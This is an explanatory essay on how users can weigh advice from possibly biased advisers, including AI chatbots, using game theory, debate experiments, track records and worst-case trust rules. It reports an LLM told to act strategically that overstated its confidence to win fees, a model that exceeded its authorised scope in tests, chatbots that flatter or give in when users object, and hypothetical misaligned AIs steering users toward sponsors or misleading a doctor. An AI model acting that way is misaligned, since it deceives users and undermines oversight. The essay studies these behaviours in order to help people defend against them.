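Suppose an adviser earns commission on policy A and knows what share of claims the policy's insurer pays. He can show the customer an official record of the figure or say nothing, but he can't fake it. If she assumed that silence meant an average insurer, which pays 50% of claims, every adviser with a higher figure would show it. Silence would then mean a figure below 50%, or 25% on average if all figures are equally common, so every adviser with a figure above 25% would rather show it too. The argument repeats until only the adviser with the worst possible figure has nothing to gain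 by showing it. The customer therefore learns the figure however biased the adviser is, whereas with cheap talk, which she couldn't check, a bias of 0.12 left him able to convey only "low" or "high".

This works only if the customer is suspicious of silence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between advisers can sometimes get the facts to a less sophisticated customer. If two well-informed advisers want opposite outcomes, each has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide, so the customer doesn't need to work out what either one's silence means.

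The argument weakens if the adviser might not know the answer. Suppose 30% of advisers don't have the claims figure and can't prove that they lack it. Those who have it will stay silent whenever it is below about 35%, because the customer can't distinguish them from advisers who don't know. When an adviser is silent, she will assume the figure is about 35% on average, which is too generous to the worst insurers. Silent chatbots benefit from the same doubt, since an ordinary chatbot often lacks the relevant data.

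Asking for reasons that can be checked won't expose an omission if the user doesn't know the omitted fact exists. A customer who has never heard of a separate limit on flood claims won't notice that her adviser hasn't mentioned one. An opposing adviser is most valuable here. She can ask a second chatbot what someone selling a rival policy would say against the one she is considering, then check those objections against the policy document.

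Checking also takes effort, and an adviser can give more reasons than anyone would want to verify. Suppose a chatbot supports its recommendation with 20 references and misrepresents four of them. If the user checks three at random, she has a 51% chance of finding at least one of those four. She should choose which three to check after receiving the answer, so that the chatbot can't tailor its answer to those three.

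### Letting two AI advisers argue

A debate combines opposing advisers with claims that the user can check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to questions about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%.

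Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. On every kind of task, the judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But debate clearly improved on the judges' unaided answers only when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

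An insurance policy is much like the story in these experiments, because it is a long document that the adviser can quote and the customer hasn't read. But the customer can open the policy and check the quotations herself. The researchers also made sure that somebody argued for the right answer, whereas two real chatbots might share a mistake or a sponsor and never disagree.

She can make the chatbots disagree by asking one to argue for policy A and the other for policy B, with each quoting the policy wording. A chatbot instructed to sell A may argue weakly for B, so she should then have them swap sides. If the second chatbot to argue for B makes a much stronger case, B may be better than it first seemed, and the first chatbot to argue for it may be biased toward A.

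## Learning from an adviser's track record

A user who returns to the same adviser can record what it recommended and how things turned out, then use that record to decide how much to trust it next time. She can also use the record to interpret the adviser's statements about how sure it is.

### Keeping score

A simple rule turns a record into an estimate of how often the adviser will be right:

(right answers + 1) / (total answers + 2)

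The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the user starts by treating every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. An adviser that has been right 18 times out of 20 gets an estimate of 19/22, or about 86%. The rule pulls estimates from short records strongly toward 50%, so an adviser that has been right in both of two cases gets 75%, not 100%. Even 20 cases leave a lot of doubt, since 18 right answers give a 95% probability that the adviser's true reliability is between 70% and 97%.

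The estimate applies only to cases of the same kind. Suppose nobody behind the adviser stood to gain from its answers to 16 of the 20 questions, and it got all 16 right. It stood to earn a commission on the other four, and it got two right. The rule gives 17/18, or 94%, for questions without a commission and 3/6, or 50%, for those with one. A user who applied the overall 86% to her next insurance purchase, on which the adviser would earn a commission, would trust it far too much.

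She should therefore keep separate tallies for different subjects, and for questions on which somebody stands to gain. It also helps to keep a separate tally for each option the adviser recommends. The adviser in the original insurance example was right 78% of the time overall, but 72% of the time when it recommended A and 90% when it recommended B.

A user should also track how often an adviser is right at each level of confidence it states. If a chatbot gave 20 answers with 90% confidence and 14 were right, she should read its next "90%" as about 68%. She should record each piece of advice when she receives it, including advice she doesn't follow, because she may later remember only the successes or the disasters.

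### Advisers who are honest until a lie pays

Sorting a record by subject won't help if the adviser adjusts its honesty to the stakes. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who is either a friend, who wants what the customer wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The customer finds out after each decision whether the advice was good, and some decisions matter more than others. An enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, to keep the customer's trust, and lies when a decision is important enough to be worth losing it.

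Suppose an adviser working against a customer would earn $5 by steering her to the wrong phone insurance and $500 by steering her to the wrong life insurance. If she caught him lying about the phone insurance, he would lose his chance at the $500, so the smaller lie pays only if the risk of getting caught is below 1%. If the risk is higher, he gives her good advice on ten small purchases and then lies about the life insurance.

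If every enemy answers honestly until the customer asks about life insurance, ten good answers before then are no evidence that the adviser is a friend. A customer who started out thinking there was a 30% chance that her adviser was an enemy should still think so when she asks that question, even though the scoring rule gives the adviser 11/12, or 92%. Some enemies in Sobel's model lie earlier, so there an honest record does make it more likely that the adviser is a friend.

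In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) also make clients uncertain about the adviser's ability. If biased and unbiased advisers both report truthfully, clients learn about their ability but not their integrity. Suppose 30% of advisers are biased, and all advisers are right 90% of the time while the biased ones are still reporting truthfully. After ten right answers in a row, the chance that an adviser is biased is still 30%. If biased advisers had sometimes given in to their bias and were right only 82% of the time, the same ten answers would lower that chance to 14%.

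A client may benefit from advisers who lie early. She makes more mistakes at first, but she can replace the advisers whose recommendations turn out badly, and those advisers are more likely than average to be biased. Pavesi and Scotti find that she benefits overall only if she cares enough about her later decisions. They also find that early lying helps her choose better advisers when most advisers are competent, because she then has little to learn about their ability.

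A user can't make her chatbot lie early, but she can ask it about a large imaginary purchase before making a real one. Its answer is informative as long as it doesn't detect the test.

### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Concern for reputation can also distort the advice of well-meaning advisers. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris considered an adviser who shares the decision-maker's interests and wants her to keep listening to him. If biased advisers are known for recommending A, he looks biased whenever he recommends it, so he may avoid recommending A even when it is the right choice.

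In the insurance example, the chance that the adviser was paid rose from 30% to 46% if he said "A" and fell to zero if he said "B". An unpaid adviser who thinks A is slightly better may therefore say "B" to protect his credibility for a more important question. But if unpaid advisers say "B" regardless of the facts, the customer learns nothing about the policies from hearing it. Advice that goes against an adviser's suspected interest deserves full weight only if he isn't giving it to look honest.

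Pavesi and Scotti give the example of a patient who intends to leave any doctor who recommends a treatment that doctors profit from. A doctor with no financial interest may then never recommend the treatment, even to a patient who needs it. In Morris's model, advisers who care strongly enough about their reputations convey nothing. Pavesi and Scotti show that this result depends on clients having no doubt about the adviser's ability. If clients are also judging ability, advisers who care strongly about reputation can still convey something useful, because they also want to be right.

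A developer that feared accusations of favouritism could make the mistake of training its model to play down the developer's own products. Finke and Casper's results show little sign of this so far, as none of the seven companies' models was measurably harsher on its own maker than on rivals.

### An agent that earns a fee for sounding confident

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who doesn't know whether an AI agent is honest or how able it is. The agent knows how likely it is to succeed at a task and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself. The agent earns a fee for every task she delegates, whether or not it succeeds, and she sees how well it performs only on those tasks.

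Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to a person. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends effort she values at 6, so she gains 4. If she delegates it for a fee of 2 and the agent succeeds with probability p, she gains 10p − 2 on average, so delegating is better when p is above 60%. Half of all tasks are easy for the agent, and it succeeds at 90% of them. The other half are hard, and it succeeds at 20% of them.

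With an honest agent, she would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, gaining 5.5 per task on average. A strategic agent cares only about its fees and might say "confident" every time. If half of agents are honest and half are strategic, then out of 100 tasks, agents say "confident" about all 50 easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. The success rate after a "confident" report is:

(50 × 0.90 + 25 × 0.20) / 75 ≈ 67%

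She should still delegate, but her average gain falls to 4.5, so she loses two-thirds of the benefit of having an honest agent. If only a fifth of agents are honest, the agents together say "confident" about 40 of the hard tasks, and the success rate drops to 53/90, or 59%. She then does better by ignoring the reports and doing everything herself, so the honest agents lose their work too. In this example, delegating stops being worthwhile when fewer than one in four agents is honest.

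Arghal and colleagues prove that, in a game of two rounds, the prospect of future fees isn't enough to keep a strategic agent honest. Suppose the user believed that every agent reported truthfully. If an agent said "confident" and failed, she would assume that the task had been easy and the agent had been unlucky, as happens one time in ten, so her opinion of its honesty wouldn't change. Honest reporting wouldn't last, because a strategic agent with a hard task could claim to be confident, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing.

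If the user instead expects strategic agents to say "confident" every time, she can learn from what happens. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent and 20% are easy for a less able one. Suppose also that she starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able.

| What she sees in the first round | Chance it is honest | Chance it is able | Success rate if it says "confident" next time |
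|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| "Confident", then success | 45% | 74% | 73% |
| "Confident", then failure | 10% | 32% | 48% |
| "Not confident", so she does it herself | 100% | 20% | 90% |

One observation can move a user's beliefs about an agent's honesty and ability in opposite directions. If the agent admits that a task is hard, it looks more honest but less able. If it says "confident" and succeeds, it looks more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents say "confident" more often and sometimes succeed even when they are bluffing.

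If the agent bluffs and fails, it loses its next task, since 48% is below the 60% she needs. Bluffing can still earn it more than admitting the truth. On a hard task, a bluff earns a fee of 2 immediately and has a 20% chance of succeeding, in which case the agent earns 2 again in the next round, for an average total of 2.4. Admitting the truth earns nothing now and 2 later. The agent would admit the truth only if the later fee, which can stand for all its future business with her, counted for more than 1.25 times as much as the present one. Even then it would sometimes bluff, because if it never did, she would go back to treating failures as bad luck.

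A good reputation can make bluffing more attractive. If the user trusts an agent enough to delegate to it even after a failure, a strategic agent has no reason to admit that any task is hard. At lower levels of trust, even when the agent values future fees enough to limit its bluffing, it may bluff more often as her trust grows. A long run of successes may therefore lead her to stop checking when a failure would harm the agent least.

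An agent may also have a reason to understate its confidence. If the user does a task herself, she never sees how the agent would have done, so it can hide a likely failure by discouraging her from delegating. Arghal and colleagues find that understating confidence on easy tasks can be part of a stable outcome only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

### A language model in the agent's place

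Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They told it that it was a strategic agent of high ability and should maximise its own payoff. They also told it whether its chance of success on each task was 85% or 15%. They repeated this 4,000 times, varying how much the first round's fee counted compared with the second's and what the user believed about the agent's honesty and ability.

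The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had only a 15% chance of completing, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. It bluffed less than the theory predicts for an agent whose reputation is secure, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. The 56% bluffing rate came from a prompt that made the model work out the payoffs before it chose, and other prompts produced rates of up to 86%.

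No people took part, so the researchers calculated how much a user would lose by relying on these reports. A user who took them at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, she could recover less than a third of this loss. She could not recover the rest because the model gave the same "confident" report for easy and hard tasks, so being more suspicious of the reports would not help her tell the tasks apart.

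In another experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice questions in mathematics and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The game doubled that 9-point gap and halved the difference between the model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. When the model claimed to be at least 90% sure, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

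This is good evidence that a payoff can distort a model's reports even when the model knows the truth. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, since it comes from one model whose instructions described it as strategic and said that its reports need not match the truth. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study, telling models to maximise their payoff hardly changed how much they revealed, but those models could report any number, so a receiver could subtract a constant exaggeration. A receiver cannot make that correction when the model can only choose between "confident" and "not confident".

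### Whether people learn from feedback

People can learn to correct an AI system's misstated confidence if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants had to say whether the AI was right, and learned the answer immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. Each participant had 50 trials with an AI that stated its confidence in one of four ways.

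| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so higher confidence meant lower accuracy | 42% | 69% |

Participants adapted to confidence that was too high or too low about as well as to undistorted confidence. Reversed confidence was much harder to adapt to. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who faced it got 60% or less right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

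The AI's confidence in this experiment was unusually informative. Someone who knew how to interpret it could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If an AI like this is overconfident, people can require a higher stated confidence before believing it. That wouldn't help much with one that says "confident" about everything, because its reports don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Biased sources are also harder to learn about than plainly bad ones. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. Before each choice, participants saw how five experts at a news station had voted. At one station each expert was right 75% of the time, at another they voted at random, and at a third they were wrong 75% of the time. At the fourth they were biased towards blue, voting for it 90%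 of the time when it was better and 50% of the time when green was better.

In one experiment, 123 people completed 28 rounds with each station and were told the right answer every time. They learned to trust the helpful station, give little weight to the random one and do the opposite of what the misleading one recommended. However, they corrected too little for the station that was biased towards blue. When three of its five experts voted for blue, participants were close to undecided, although there was an 81% chance that green was better, since blue would usually have won more votes if it were better.

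Another 111 people received only uncertain feedback, from a second panel whose members each voted correctly 75% of the time. They still learned to treat the helpful and misleading stations differently, but on average they showed no sign of correcting for the bias towards blue. An adviser with a sponsor is much more like the biased station than the misleading one, because much of its advice is good and its errors favour one side.

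### When the adviser's intentions change

A record is also harder to interpret if the adviser's intentions change. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, studied 16 pairs of people in a game where one person predicted the result of a lottery and the other, who had better information, gave advice. The researchers changed whether the adviser gained by helping or by misleading during the game. The best explanation of the players' choices was that they tracked both how good the advice was and how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing. They relied more on their estimate of the advice's accuracy when they thought the adviser's intentions were stable.

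*Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* (2026), which uses a version of the same game, distinguishes changes in an adviser's strategy from errors he makes while his strategy stays the same. A user who keeps a record has to make the same distinction whenever the adviser makes several mistakes in a row.

Suppose a chatbot gets 18 answers right and then two wrong. The scoring rule ignores the order and gives an 86% chance that the next answer will be right. But suppose the user knows that the original version was right 90% of the time, and initially assigns a 10% chance that the company replaced it just before the two errors with a version that is right only half the time. The old version would make two errors in a row 1% of the time, and the new one 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the chatbot was replaced is now 74%, and the chance that its next answer will be right is only 61%.

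### Judging an adviser by whether it agrees

When people can't check whether an adviser was right, they may judge it by whether it agrees with what they already believe. This is reasonable to a point, since a good adviser will often agree with someone who is usually right. But a flatterer will agree with them too, so people can't tell the two apart by agreement alone.

Suppose a user has five opinions and is 90% sure of each. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. A good chatbot would agree with each opinion 82% of the time:

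0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

A useless chatbot would agree with her half the time. If she starts with even odds that the chatbot is good or useless, and it agrees with all five of her opinions, she should be 92% confident that it is good. But a flatterer would agree every time. If she had started with even odds between a good chatbot and a flatterer, the same five answers should have lowered her confidence that it was good from 50% to 27%.

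She can make the opposite mistake about a chatbot that corrects her. If her five opinions all rest on one misunderstanding, a good chatbot may contradict every one of them. If she treated these as five separate disagreements, she would conclude that the chatbot had less than a 1% chance of being good.

Comparing advice with one's own information works better when that information is unbiased and comes from a source other than the adviser. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, had people guess whether a hidden pot contained mostly red or mostly blue balls. In each round, an adviser privately drew three balls and recommended a colour. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, and nobody learned its majority colour until the end. Some advisers earned money whenever the guesser chose a particular colour, regardless of what was in the pot.

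Some guessers also drew one ball of their own each round. They followed advice much more often when it matched the balls they had drawn, and they were less likely to follow wrong advice than guessers who drew none. But their guesses weren't more accurate overall. The balls were also fair evidence about the pot, which a user's existing opinions about insurance may not be.

### Distrust of advisers who change their minds

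In Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, guessers who drew no balls had no reason to reject advice, because even an adviser who might be biased was more likely to be right than wrong. Yet they followed human advisers who might be biased only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow the advice if the adviser had just switched colours, and also the longer the adviser had been recommending the same colour.

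Participants had some reason to be put off both by repeated recommendations and by a switch. An adviser who earns money from red guesses has no reason to switch to blue, so a switch suggests that he is unbiased. It also suggests that the balls he has drawn are almost evenly divided, which makes his new recommendation less certain. Participants seem to have understood that switching is a sign of being unbiased, because those whose advisers switched more often later rated them as more likely to be unbiased. When participants knew that every adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer put them off, but a switch still did.

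Guessers followed computer advisers more often than human ones, and Kamijo and colleagues conclude that automated advice may reduce this distrust of both consistent and revised recommendations. The evidence is clearest for a computer that participants knew was unbiased. When a possibly biased computer changed its recommendation, compliance fell almost as much as it did with a human adviser. The researchers also told participants exactly how the computer chose its recommendations and how often it made errors, which no company does for its chatbot.

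When a chatbot changes its recommendation, how much weight the change deserves depends on what prompted it. If it switches from policy A to policy B after receiving information that A excludes basement flooding, the user can check the exclusion and decide whether it matters. If it switches because the user objected, it may only be giving in, as the more agreeable chatbots in Naveed and Fain's test often did.

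### Whether an AI adviser's record stays useful

A broker with a ten-year record is still the same person, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot or rewrite its instructions while keeping the chatbot's name. Maier and colleagues suspected that this had happened to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT more flattering without changing its name.

A user who knows that the model has changed can keep the old record but give it less weight. If she counts each old case as a quarter of a case, 18 right answers out of 20 become 4.5 out of 5, and the scoring rule gives 5.5/7, or 79%. The right weight is a matter of judgement. A new sponsorship deal could make the old record worthless for insurance but not for grammar, and a user who doesn't hear about the deal won't know to start a new record.

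An adviser's record with one person also may not apply to anyone else. In Wu and colleagues' airline trials, models on average recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy. A student who has had good travel advice from a chatbot can't assume that her parents will get equally good advice.

Users also never learn many of the outcomes. Someone who makes one insurance claim in 20 years sees only once in that time how her insurer pays. If her adviser steered her to a policy that costs $200 a year too much and the insurer pays her claim in full, she will probably record the advice as good. Users can check computer code, arithmetic and short-term forecasts much sooner. But sponsors gain less from wrong arithmetic than from a sale, so a user's record will probably grow fastest on tasks where a hidden incentive matters least.

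The reputation models also assume that the adviser loses something if the user catches it misleading her. A language model has no income to lose, and one that remembers nothing between conversations can't try to win a customer's trust over ten small purchases, but the company that runs it can. An operator could tell its chatbot to favour the sponsor only on purchases above $1,000, and customers would see honest advice on everything cheaper.

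The company's reputation therefore has to keep the advice honest. This can work quickly when a fault is obvious, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. It works less well when few customers notice the steering, or when they stay because the chatbot is useful for other things. A company about to close or sell its service has even less to lose, like Arghal and colleagues' strategic agent in the final round, when it has no future fees to protect.

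### Sharing records between users

Users could learn much faster by pooling their records. If 2,000 people each contributed one case and the adviser was right in 1,800 of them, its reliability would almost certainly be between 88% and 92%, a much narrower range than one based on 18 right answers out of 20. They could collect those cases within days, before the company replaced the model. With enough cases, they could compare how the adviser treats different customers and detect steering too rare for any one user to notice.

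A shared record would also give the company more to lose. Suppose it misleads 1,000 customers, each of whom has a 1% chance of finding out. If those who find out simply leave, the company loses about ten customers. If they tell everyone, the company keeps its secret only if nobody finds out, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Arghal and colleagues' model also covers this situation, since their results are the same whether one user returns or many users share a public record. A shared record can therefore make misleading people riskier for the company, but it doesn't guarantee honest reporting.

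Pooled records would have to be based on checked outcomes rather than user satisfaction. Satisfaction ratings would favour chatbots that flatter, because people rate a chatbot more highly when it agrees with them. Ratings could also miss bias, since most of the shoppers whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbots tried to persuade reported none. Whoever keeps the records would also have to exclude fake entries from companies and allow for the possibility that people with complaints are the most eager to contribute.

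Even a large track record can mislead people who don't sort it by what the adviser stood to gain. Suppose an adviser stood to earn a commission in 100 of 2,000 shared cases, and was right in 60 of those and in 1,800 of the other 1,900. Its overall accuracy would be 93%, but someone asking it which insurance policy to buy should expect about 60% if it earns a commission on the sale.

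## Deciding how far to act on the advice

A user can test her adviser, question it, get a second opinion and keep a record, and still not know whether it is acting in her interest. She then has to decide how far to act on its advice. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out the best rule for someone who knows how likely her adviser is to be honest but has no idea what a dishonest one would say.

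### The trust region

In their model, the adviser truthfully reports what it believes with probability α, the alignment probability. Otherwise it can say anything. The user can't tell which kind of adviser she has, so she judges each way of responding to advice by the average payoff it guarantees:

α × (payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest payoff that any other reports could cause)

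Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best response always takes the same form. The user takes some range of reported beliefs, the trust region, at face value. If a report falls outside it, she acts on a belief at the region's edge instead, choosing the one that would serve her best if the report were true. She trusts the adviser completely if the region covers every possible belief, and ignores the adviser if it contains only what she already believed.

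Suppose a customer has no idea whether her policy covers a flooded basement, and her adviser knows. She has to state a probability, and her loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Without advice she says 50% and loses 0.25. Now the adviser, which is honest with probability 0.8, says "certainly yes". If she treats this as a probability q, and does the same in reverse for "certainly no", her expected loss in the worst case is:

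0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q²

Believing the adviser completely (q = 1) gives a loss of 0.20. The smallest loss is 0.16, at q = 0.8. She should therefore read "certainly yes" as 80%, which lowers her loss if the adviser is lying and raises it only slightly if it isn't.

If α is one half or less, she can do no better than stay at 50%. Doing the opposite of what a mostly dishonest adviser says doesn't help, because the adviser doesn't always have to lie and can tell the truth if she plans to reverse it.

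### Why more options can make advice more useful

Someone who must choose one of two policies can't follow advice partially. If each policy is equally likely to be better, a guess is right half the time. In the worst case, the adviser's choice is right with probability α, so following it is better than guessing only if α is above one half, as in Duijf's model.

If a user must choose among ten policies, each equally likely to be the best, a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right. Following the adviser improves her odds once α, the probability that the adviser is honest, is above one tenth. Even an adviser that is honest only 30% of the time would triple her chance of picking the best policy.

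The threshold falls because a dishonest adviser has more trouble hiding the information an honest one would give. The advice is worthless only if each message is equally likely whichever policy is best. When policy 7 is best, an honest adviser says "policy 7", so that message has a probability of at least α, the chance that the adviser is honest. If the advice is worthless, the message must be at least that likely when any other policy is best. The same goes for the other nine messages. The ten probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so if α is above one tenth, the advice must carry some information.

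Advice that clears a low threshold can still be poor. At α = 0.3, it could be wrong 70% of the time, so following it makes sense only if the alternative is a guess. A customer who would find the best policy 40% of the time by herself should follow this adviser only if α is above 0.4.

How likely an adviser must be to be honest before a person should follow the advice also depends on the choices she has. Dworczak and Smolin show that if the only decision is whether to operate on a patient, this threshold is never below one half, even if the patient might have any of ten illnesses. It is higher if the stakes are unequal. Suppose switching insurers would save a customer $100 if the new one is better and cost her $300 if it is worse, and the two are equally likely. Following an honest adviser would save her $50 on average, because she would switch only when the new insurer is better. A dishonest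 adviser could make her switch only when it is worse, which would cost her $150 on average. She should therefore follow the advice only if the probability that the adviser is honest is above 150/(150 + 50), or 75%.

### Why extreme reports get pulled back

Real advisers are often unsure, and their reports then range from near-certainty to a slight lean. Dworczak and Smolin's main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs more tests. An AI system reads the X-ray and reports a probability that the patient is sick, and the doctor has evidence of her own from an interview. Before any evidence, sickness and health are equally likely, and the AI's honest reports would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should trust these reports:

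| Alignment probability α | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the chance that the AI is honest (α) is 80%, a report of 99% counts as a 67% chance that the patient is sick. Out of 1,000 patients, an honest AI reads the X-rays of 800 and reports a probability above 67% for about 261, whose real chance of being sick averages 84%. A misaligned AI reads the other 200 and can do the most harm by giving high reports to the 100 who look healthiest, whose real chance averages 25%. The average real chance across all 361 patients with high reports is 67%.

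If the doctor believed reports of up to 90%, the misaligned AI could report a chance of sickness above 90% for its 100 healthiest-looking patients. Only 80 honest reports would be that high, so patients with reports above 90% would have an average 56% chance of being sick. Moderate reports are safe to believe because a misaligned AI whose goal is to do damage gains nothing by making them.

If the AI is honest, the doctor can miss a sick patient by treating its extreme reports as more moderate. Suppose her interview alone suggests a 20% chance of sickness and the AI reports 99%. Taking the report at face value would make her 96% sure that the patient was sick. If she counts it as 67%, she reaches only 34% and orders no tests. Under this rule, the AI's report can never lead her to order tests without some support from her own evidence.

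If missing an illness is worse than ordering a needless test, the doctor should believe more of the AI's alarming reports and fewer of its reassuring ones.

### Where an alignment probability would come from

The model's results all depend on α, and nobody publishes a value for it for any chatbot. Users can't get α from a chatbot's track record, because the record reflects skill as well as honesty and covers only the questions they have already asked.

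Developers measure how often their models misbehave in particular tests. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra model never tried to exceed its authorised scope in testing, while an earlier model, Sol, did so 48% of the time without safeguards. These rates describe agents carrying out tasks, and a model that stays within its permissions could still follow an operator's instruction to favour a sponsor. The large difference between the two models also shows that one model's rate may not apply to the next.

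Even specialists with access to an AI system find it hard to put a number on their confidence in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a structured argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must hold. A reader would need 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in each part, though they note that several independent arguments for the same claim might support greater confidence in it.

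A user can get around part of this problem by working out how high α would have to be and asking whether it is clearly higher or lower than that. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a study of AI agents that consult other agents, gives a formula for this break-even level of trust:

harm from bad advice / (gain from good advice + harm from bad advice)

The gain from good advice and the loss from bad advice are both changes in how often she succeeds, compared with deciding alone. If she is right 60% of the time by herself, 90% with good advice and 40% with bad, the break-even level is 20/(30 + 20), or 40%. The more she knows, the surer she should be of an adviser before deferring to it. If she were already right 80% of the time by herself, and good advice still raised that to 90% while bad advice lowered it by 20 points, the break-even level would be 20/(10 + 20), or 67%.

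By this formula, the AI models in Robinson and colleagues' experiments should have followed advice only if the adviser was more than about two-thirds likely to be helpful, because they gained about 20 points from helpful advice and lost about 41 from malicious advice.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

An adviser that earns a commission has an incentive to make a sale, but not to ruin the customer. Dworczak and Smolin say their worst case means only that the user can't rule out anything the AI might say, not that the AI is hostile. But users often can rule some things out, and planning for the worst case can then leave them much worse off.

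In the insurance example, the customer thought there was a 30% chance that A's seller was paying her adviser. If she assumed that a paid adviser might say anything, the worst case would be that it recommended whichever policy looked worse, and either recommendation would then be right only 66% of the time. Because she knows that any payment comes from A's seller, she can be 72% confident in a recommendation of A and 90% confident in a recommendation of B. She would follow the recommendation under either assumption. But if switching to B were enough trouble that she wanted to be at least 80% sure first, assuming the worst case would lead her to reject a recommendation of B that was 90% likely to be right.

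Her belief about the adviser's motive helps only if it is correct. If B's seller were secretly the one paying the adviser, a recommendation of B would justify 72% confidence instead of 90%. The worst-case rule gives up some of the benefit of good advice to protect against that mistake.

Models of human advisers usually assume more moderate motives. *Ethics and Trust in the Market for Financial Advisors* (Gervais and Thanassoulis, 2025) models investment funds that pay commissions to influence financial advisers, who also care about ethics and their careers. Such an adviser might sell a client an expensive fund but would be unlikely to choose the one most likely to bankrupt her.

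An adviser's hidden incentives matter most when one of the options is disastrous. Suppose an honest adviser would save an insurance customer $300, and there is a 10% chance that her adviser is dishonest. If a dishonest adviser would only steer her towards policies that pay it a commission, at a cost to her of $200, following the advice gains her $250 on average. But if it might recommend anything, including a policy without flood cover that would cost her $10,000 on average, following the advice could lose her $730 on average. She can avoid having to decide which assumption is right by first removing every policy without flood cover. If the worst remaining policy would cost her $500, following the advice gains her at least $220 on average, whatever the adviser's incentives.

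*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models someone who asks an AI that may be misaligned which patients need a treatment, and checks its claims against existing data. Suppose she knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, and the AI says that these patients all belong to a group that makes up 60% of the population. This claim fits her data, since it would mean that two-thirds of the group need treatment, so she treats the whole group. In the worst case, nobody in that group needed it, and the patients who did were all in the other group.

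Her data therefore can't catch every lie, but she can limit how many patients the AI's advice affects. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and she gives the AI only a detail that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause her to treat at most that 1% wrongly. This also limits how many people an honest AI can help. Fudenberg and Liang find that each extra patient whose treatment depends on the AI improves the best outcome and worsens the worst one, so how many patients to include depends on how likely she thinks the AI is to be aligned.

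### When to check first

The user can also check the advice before she acts on it. Suppose the adviser has said "A", which has a 28% chance of being wrong. A mistake would cost her $300, and a conclusive check, such as an hour with the policy documents and a phone call, would cost her $20 in time and money. Acting without checking would cost her 0.28 × $300 = $84 on average, so she should check. At these costs, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 20/300, or about 7%, so she should also check "B", which has a 10% chance of being wrong.

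Most checks aren't conclusive. A check that catches half of all mistakes and never raises a false alarm would save her $42 on average, so it would still be worth paying $20 for. If it caught only a fifth of them, it would save her about $17 and wouldn't be worth the price.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) points out that early checks find the obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as redoing the work or consulting an expert, cost more and more. If the policy passes a check that catches half of all mistakes, the chance that it is the wrong one falls from 28% to 16%. Her average loss from the remaining risk is about $49, so paying an expert $50 to remove it would be slightly too much.

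A check is worthless if its result couldn't change what someone does. If a homeowner must have insurance and only one insurer will cover her house, she gains nothing by finding out whether the adviser was paid to recommend it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave AI models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. In 32 of them, the best choice was not to test. The models sometimes paid for a test in those scenarios, even when the result could only make them surer of a decision they would have made anyway.

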